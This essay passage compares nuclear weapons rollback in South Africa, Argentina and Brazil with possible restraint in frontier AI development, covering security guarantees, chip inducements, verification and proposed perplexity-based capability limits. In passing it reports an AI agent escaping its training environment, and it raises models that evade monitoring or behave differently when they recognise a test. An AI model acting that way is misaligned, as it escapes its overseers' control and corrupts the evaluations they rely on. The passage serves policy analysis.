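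De Klerk also had allies inside the government. Van Wyk and Möser found a foreign ministry memorandum from September 1988 in which officials argued against the bomb. The officials asked whom South Africa could usefully attack in such a thinly populated region, and noted that the supposed deterrent had stopped neither ANC attacks nor sanctions. Under Botha, the generals and intelligence chiefs had pushed the ministry aside, but it regained influence in 1989, much as the domestic model would predict. De Klerk told Möser in 2017 that the improved security situation had "robbed" potential opponents of their arguments. If his memory is right, he disarmed because he wanted to bring South Africa back into international life, and the end of the threat made disarmament politically easy.

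A less flattering explanation is that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to an ANC government. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* treats this as a central motive. Sagan infers it because officials burned the programme's records and dismantled the bombs before inspectors arrived. De Klerk never gave it as a reason, and Waldo Stumpf, who ran the Atomic Energy Corporation, denied that it was one. Möser's archival study *Disarming Apartheid* (2024) found no evidence for it in documents or interviews, according to MacKinnon's 2025 review.

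That last finding seems too strong if applied to the whole government. In their earlier article, van Wyk and Möser cite a memorandum of 17 November 1989 recording that the Atomic Energy Corporation wanted to join the NPT quickly because the ANC might take over. Niel Barnard, then head of intelligence, later called that prospect an important reason for dismantling the arsenal. The lack of archival evidence also counts for less because officials burned so many files. But the burning is weaker evidence than Sagan supposes, because officials had reason to destroy records whoever governed next. According to the same memorandum, they planned to admit that they had enriched uranium to weapons grade while hiding that they had made bombs. Fear of the ANC probably won support for de Klerk's decision among officials, but nobody has shown that it led him to make it.

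### Why pressure failed for so long

Horton, an American air force officer, concludes that South Africa disarmed "in spite of US nonproliferation measures". The United States began to penalise the programme in 1975 and then withheld reactor fuel that South Africa had already paid for. South Africa turned to European suppliers and improved its own enrichment.

*I at Least Want to Be Guilty* attributes the failure to the lack of a promise that the punishment would end if South Africa gave up the bomb. The country's leaders believed the threats and felt the sanctions, but they expected to be punished either way because of apartheid. Andre Buys, who later chaired the working group on nuclear strategy, described the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." Coe makes the converse point about Pakistan, which expected its reward whatever it did.

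American politics made such a promise almost impossible. President Reagan was willing to separate the nuclear issue from apartheid, but Congress overrode his veto in 1986 to pass sanctions that covered both. That year, an American envoy told South Africa's foreign minister that relief from the wider sanctions would depend on political reform. Combining the demands made the nuclear one less effective, though few people would now say that Washington should have tolerated apartheid in return for an NPT signature.

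De Klerk gave way on both apartheid and the bomb. President Bush lifted the main American sanctions on the day South Africa joined the NPT, although the law's five conditions for lifting them concerned apartheid and political freedom. Horton is therefore right about the measures aimed at the bomb, but the sanctions against apartheid gave de Klerk a strong reason to end South Africa's isolation, and disarming was part of that. Outside powers also influenced when South Africa signed. According to MacKinnon, Möser shows that Washington and Moscow together pressed South Africa's neighbours to join the treaty so that de Klerk could present his own accession at home as a success.

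Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, draws on dozens of interviews with the policymakers and finds partial support for security, bureaucratic and economic explanations. He warns that the case cannot decide between them because their predictions overlap. His warning is fair for why South Africa built the bomb, but the order of events gives slightly more evidence about why it stopped. The threat fell first, and that was not enough by itself to end the programme, at least in the short time that Botha remained in office.

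### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil had less to give up than South Africa because neither had built a bomb. Both were under military rule for most of the 1970s, when they began programmes that could eventually have produced nuclear weapons. Neither was then fully bound by the treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America. Argentina announced in November 1983 that it could enrich uranium, just before its generals handed power to an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín. Brazil's armed forces ran a secret enrichment programme, which continued after a civilian, José Sarney, became president in 1985.

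The two civilian presidents then opened their most sensitive plants to each other. Sarney toured Argentina's enrichment plant in 1987, and Alfonsín visited Brazil's the following year. In September 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a deep shaft that the Brazilian air force had dug in the Amazon, apparently for nuclear tests. That November, Collor and Argentina's Carlos Menem jointly renounced nuclear explosives.

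In 1991 Argentina and Brazil set up a shared agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear plants. An agreement that December added IAEA inspections. Each government thus learned directly what its rival was doing without first having to join the NPT, which both had long condemned as unfair. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

Sagan shows that the security and domestic models can both be used to explain this case. On the security account, the two countries had not fought each other since 1828 and eventually recognised that neither was a danger to the other. But if there had been no real threat for 150 years, its absence cannot explain why the programmes began in the 1970s or why they ended when they did. Argentina also lost the Falklands War in 1982 to Britain, a nuclear power, which on the security account should have made a bomb more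 attractive.

The domestic account, which Sagan takes from the political scientist Etel Solingen, concerns economic interests. Banks, exporters and finance ministries want access to foreign markets, loans and technology. A suspicious nuclear programme endangers that access and uses public money. Protected industries, the military and state employees have less to lose from isolation. When politicians who depend on the first group take power, they tend to give up nuclear ambitions.

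This explanation fits the dates better than democracy does. The generals had already begun to improve relations, settling a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signing a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Alfonsín and Sarney built trust, but the binding commitments came under Menem and Collor, who were opening their economies. Democracy still mattered, because it weakened the officers who ran the programmes. But neither country faced a serious enemy, so democracy and trade had little to overcome, and it would be rash to expect the same result between India and Pakistan. Solingen's theory also fits South Africa poorly, since Long and Grillot found that business there took no part in the nuclear question, which was a state secret.

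### The arsenal behind the 1988 book

When *Without the Bomb* appeared in 1988, South Africa had possessed a nuclear device for about nine years. Reiss had limited his claim to overt arsenals, and he could hardly have known more than American intelligence, which suspected that South Africa had a secret arsenal but could not prove it. The CIA apparently never learned of the factory where the bombs were made and stored. Suspicion was still widespread. *The African National Congress and Apartheid South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (van Wyk and van Wyk, 2020) describes how the exiled ANC knew of a secret weapons programme and made it central to its campaign against apartheid.

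The focus on overt arsenals makes the claim easier to defend but weakens the explanation. South Africa's silence was the first phase of its nuclear strategy, so treating it as restraint mistakes part of the programme for a limit on it. The Kalahari affair of 1977 is the clearest example. President Carter wrote on a memo that he wanted "no test", and that the South Africans could lie about their plans if they had to. No test took place, and a later CIA assessment counted this as a success. But South African officials remembered the affair as the moment they committed to building weapons in secret. A study of overt restraint would record that foreign pressure prevented the test, but miss that it also encouraged the arsenal.

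In 1988 South Africa nearly ended its silence about its nuclear weapons. Horton writes that the state arms company put up a steel hangar over the Kalahari shafts that year and prepared them for a possible test. Reiss later reported that the government did this to show the superpowers its resolve during the talks on Angola. That August the foreign minister announced that South Africa could make a nuclear weapon if it wanted to. These signals are hard to reconcile with the statement in the Foreign Affairs article that the strategy never went beyond its first phase. If the talks had collapsed, South Africa might have tested a bomb in the same year that Reiss's book presented it as a case of restraint.

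Any list of countries that held back may include some whose weapons programmes were never discovered. These hidden programmes make restraint look more common than it is, and the pressures those countries were under at the time get credit for restraint that never happened. Miller's finding that no firm American ally has started a weapons programme since the late 1970s could be wrong for the same reason, though every decade of inspections and opened archives makes that less likely.

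South Africa also shows how long checking can take, even with a cooperative government. Its first declaration to the IAEA listed weapons-grade uranium but not weapons, and the inspectors concentrated on whether the quantities added up. "They never asked us, so we never had to lie," Stumpf recalled. After de Klerk's speech, the inspectors examined the weapons sites and the transfer records, and in 1994 the agency confirmed that South Africa had dismantled the bombs. Accounting for the uranium took longer because inspectors had to open and measure many drums of waste. The agency could not conclude until 2010 that no significant quantity was missing.

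## How far the nuclear cases carry over to AI

Writers on AI governance often draw on nuclear history, but rarely on the countries in Reiss's books. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and her references do not include Reiss. She sorts the works under four headings: the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. No heading covers governments that gave up a weapon or a programme. The closest match is Baker's (2023) remark, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, that South Africa's dismantlement helped the IAEA learn how to verify that a country has no undeclared plants.

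A comparison between AI and Reiss's cases therefore has to start from the cases themselves and borrow from the wider debate on nuclear analogies. Much of that debate is about controlling a technology that others want, while Reiss asked why some governments stopped wanting nuclear weapons.

### Why the comparison is worth making

The failed proliferation forecasts are the best reason to compare nuclear weapons with AI. Analysts thought that any threatened state able to build the bomb would do so, but most of these states did not. Political leaders now reason similarly about AI. According to McNamara's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, they often treat it as an arms race in which the powers that fall behind will lose their standing. Reiss's 2004 warning applies to AI too, because a company or government that thinks its rivals will build a system anyway has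 little reason to hold back.

Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, disputed the view of AI development as an arms race in a 2023 article for Time, and Hatz finds that scholars mostly agree with her about AI as a whole. Grace had looked for a nuclear precedent in 2015, when she studied the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to keep fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb. She found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. Reiss's cases support the idea of slowing down better than Szilárd's does, because they include programmes that governments funded and then stopped.

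Leaders in several of those cases also came to doubt that the bomb would do them much good. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) tries to raise the same doubt about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It argues that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by making missiles and submarines easier to find, and that a race would leave less time to negotiate about the danger. The American government has not been persuaded. Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety, according to NIPP (2026), an American policy institute.

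At least one leading developer has recently shown restraint. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped the closed environment in which it was being trained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In nuclear terms this was a cap, and OpenAI says it came "at a real competitive cost".

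Horowitz (2025) argues in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. This is a good argument against copying the NPT, but it has less force against Reiss's question, because one can ask what makes people hold back without assuming that AI resembles a nuclear weapon.

### Protection for whoever stops

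South Korea could give up its reprocessing plant because American troops stayed. An AI company that stops development mainly fears that a competitor will take its customers and reach more powerful systems first, and no ally can promise to prevent that. Countries have a similar problem. According to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. If the United States stopped for a year and China did not, the United States would probably lose its lead.

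A guarantee makes more sense for smaller states. An American ally might forgo building its own frontier AI (the most capable models) if Washington promised to share its systems and defend the ally against attacks that use AI. The ally would then have to decide how much to trust that promise, as South Koreans do now with the American nuclear guarantee.

The United States and China have no stronger state to protect them, so they could only offer each other assurances. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could credibly choose not to threaten its rivals with powerful AI. A promise alone is unlikely to satisfy anyone, since Russia invaded Ukraine after promising to respect its borders in return for Ukraine giving up its nuclear weapons.

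Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that states rely on threats instead, deterring one another from seeking dominance through AI by keeping the ability to sabotage each other's AI infrastructure. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, as Hatz explains. South Africa's experience suggests that such threats would work only if states expected to avoid sabotage by stopping. Its leaders expected punishment whether or not they gave up the bomb, so the punishment gave them no reason to give it up. A state that expected sabotage even after it had stopped would likewise do better to carry on and hide its data centres.

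### Chips as an inducement

Access to advanced chips is the most obvious reward for accepting limits. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan of 2024, which Hatz describes, member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together deny essential inputs to states outside the group. The plan combines a reward with a penalty, as Mehta recommends in work on nuclear reversal. Suppliers can deliver chips much faster than KEDO could build reactors, so the recipient would find out sooner whether the other side intended to keep its word. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", in which a limited number of states would have advanced AI, subject to norms on its use, and would share the benefits with the rest.

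Light-water reactors suited Sweden and North Korea as a reward for restraint partly because their spent fuel is a poor source of weapons material. Advanced AI chips are a more awkward reward, because the chips that run a hospital's software can often also help train a more dangerous model. Suppliers could instead keep the chips and offer access to finished AI services. That would be safer for the supplier, but a government would hesitate to depend on a service that a foreign company could switch off.

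The same dependence makes sanctions possible. A few companies control crucial steps in making chips, and a guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* cites ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Miller's theory implies that a threat to cut off chips would deter countries that rely on those suppliers and believe the threat. It would be less effective against a country that can make its own chips.

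A large rival might also refuse on principle. In 1946 the United States presented the United Nations with the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND conclude, in Hatz's account, that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. They add that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. The United States and China have no comparable understanding about AI.

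### New leaders and lasting reversals

De Klerk began to dismantle South Africa's arsenal within months of taking office. A new president or company board could halt an AI project at least as quickly, because stopping a training run takes no engineering. But a new leader can also remove limits. In May 2025, the Trump administration rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of advanced chips, two days before it was due to take effect. According to NIPP, the Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

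South Africa's decision lasted partly because technicians took the bombs apart and inspectors checked that they had. Argentina and Brazil still inspect each other's plants through ABACC, despite many changes of government. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses an equivalent for AI, in which countries could dismantle data centres, chips or chip factories. This would lengthen the "breakout time" that a state needs to regain a capability it has given up. It might not be enough if a state kept an AI system that could do AI research by itself, because such a system could make breakout fast even with little computing power. States might then have to delete their strongest systems and go back to weaker ones, though according to the paper, verifying the deletion looks difficult.

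A cap on AI would be more fragile than the nuclear caps, all three of which failed. North Korea needed its reactor and reprocessing plant to resume making plutonium, but a developer that secretly kept a copy of a model would need only enough chips to run it.

### Leading powers, profits and companies

No leading nuclear power has given up its arsenal. Treaties such as START cut the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, but both kept enough weapons to destroy each other. The countries Reiss studied were weaker, and several could rely on a stronger state for protection. The companies and governments leading AI development are in a position like that of the United States and Russia, so the cases of nuclear rollback are a poor guide to what they will do. Those cases are a better guide to countries that could build frontier AI but haven't yet.

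A partial reply is that nobody at the frontier of AI development is proposing rollback. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but proposes limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. The superpowers' arms control treaties are better precedents for such limits, though McNamara observes that several have collapsed in recent years.

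Money is perhaps the biggest difference. AI brings in revenue and has uses across the economy, whereas a warhead earns nothing, and its cost helped turn the Swedes against it. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers that find traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI for reasons of this kind, and proposes an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. The incentives also conflict within OpenAI. As The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* points out, the company has called for coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", in a post that also sets the goal of building an automated AI researcher.

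When Sweden switched to cheaper light-water reactors, it kept the benefits of nuclear power while moving further from a bomb. Similarly, restraint would cost AI developers much less if they could still make most of the profit with less dangerous systems. Nobody has yet shown that profit and danger can be separated this well in AI.

Solingen's explanation of nuclear restraint in Argentina and Brazil, which relies on exporters and banks, also applies poorly to AI. The exporters are often the AI developers themselves, so the kinds of businesses that restrained nuclear programmes now oppose restraint.

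A company should be easier to restrain than a country. No authority could order South Africa to disarm, whereas a government can license, inspect, fine or close a company on its own territory. Hatz finds that researchers who study domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic for this reason, and because regulators already have models in nuclear power and aviation. But governments have to be willing to use these powers, and competition between countries gives them a reason not to.

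### What inspectors could count

IAEA safeguards work because fissile material is scarce and measurable. AI has nothing that inspectors could track as well. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it. A thief can leave the original in place, so the theft does not reduce what the owner has, as a theft of plutonium would.

Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent to fissile material. They are physical, only a few companies can make them, and the large data centres that use them are hard to hide. Baker argues that, if governments prepare in advance, inspectors checking rules on very large training runs would mostly face problems that nuclear arms control has already solved. He accepts that chip-based checks cannot address every important risk. Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 work Hatz summarises, favour controlling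 chips but note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They also warn that a release of model weights could undermine the controls, since recipients would not need to repeat the training.

Developers also keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. This is one attraction of measuring the model instead, as OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). His measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and average this over the passage. The average is the log-perplexity, or loss. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, and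 at one quarter it would be 4, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross each one until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November. As Constantin notes, their post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

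A kilogram of plutonium is the same in every country, but perplexity scores differ between companies for reasons unrelated to ability. Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than its competitor OpenAI does, which lowers its models' perplexity per token. David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that a naive comparison would therefore put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Companies could largely correct for this by measuring loss per character on the same text. Until they do, both companies have a stake in whether the measure is used, so neither can judge it impartially.

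Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss. One is that loss reflects only pretraining, when a model learns from a mass of text. It leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, when rewards teach the model to solve problems and write code. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) gives his examples in *Anthropic Responds to the Idea of an AI Speed Limit*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

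OpenAI's figures support him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Changes in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may distort the comparison. Judging models by loss alone is a bit like weighing a country's uranium without testing how enriched it is.

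Kaplan also objects that companies could respond to a limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker, at almost no cost. Uranium is much harder to disguise, because diluting it to get a lower reading also makes it unusable in a bomb until someone enriches it again. His last objection is that companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. ifeng adds that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

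These are strong objections to using perplexity alone, but Pachocki did not propose that, and perplexity could still be useful as one check among several. Nuclear accounting was also incomplete. South Africa's first declaration left out its bombs, and Iraq hid a whole programme from the IAEA. Baker says the failure in Iraq was a strong motive for wider inspections.

Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first two depend on testing the model, and Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, a problem that inspectors do not face with uranium.

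Someone also has to do the checking, and outside evaluators are a more likely choice than rival companies. AI companies that inspected each other, as Argentina and Brazil do, would fear for their trade secrets, and Pachocki admits that even publishing perplexity scores lets competitors see where OpenAI stands. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to take in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk staff's. This would be closer to IAEA inspection than anything in OpenAI's proposal, but it is voluntary. A company could send its evaluators home without breaking a treaty, whereas North Korea broke an agreement and alarmed other governments when it expelled its inspectors.
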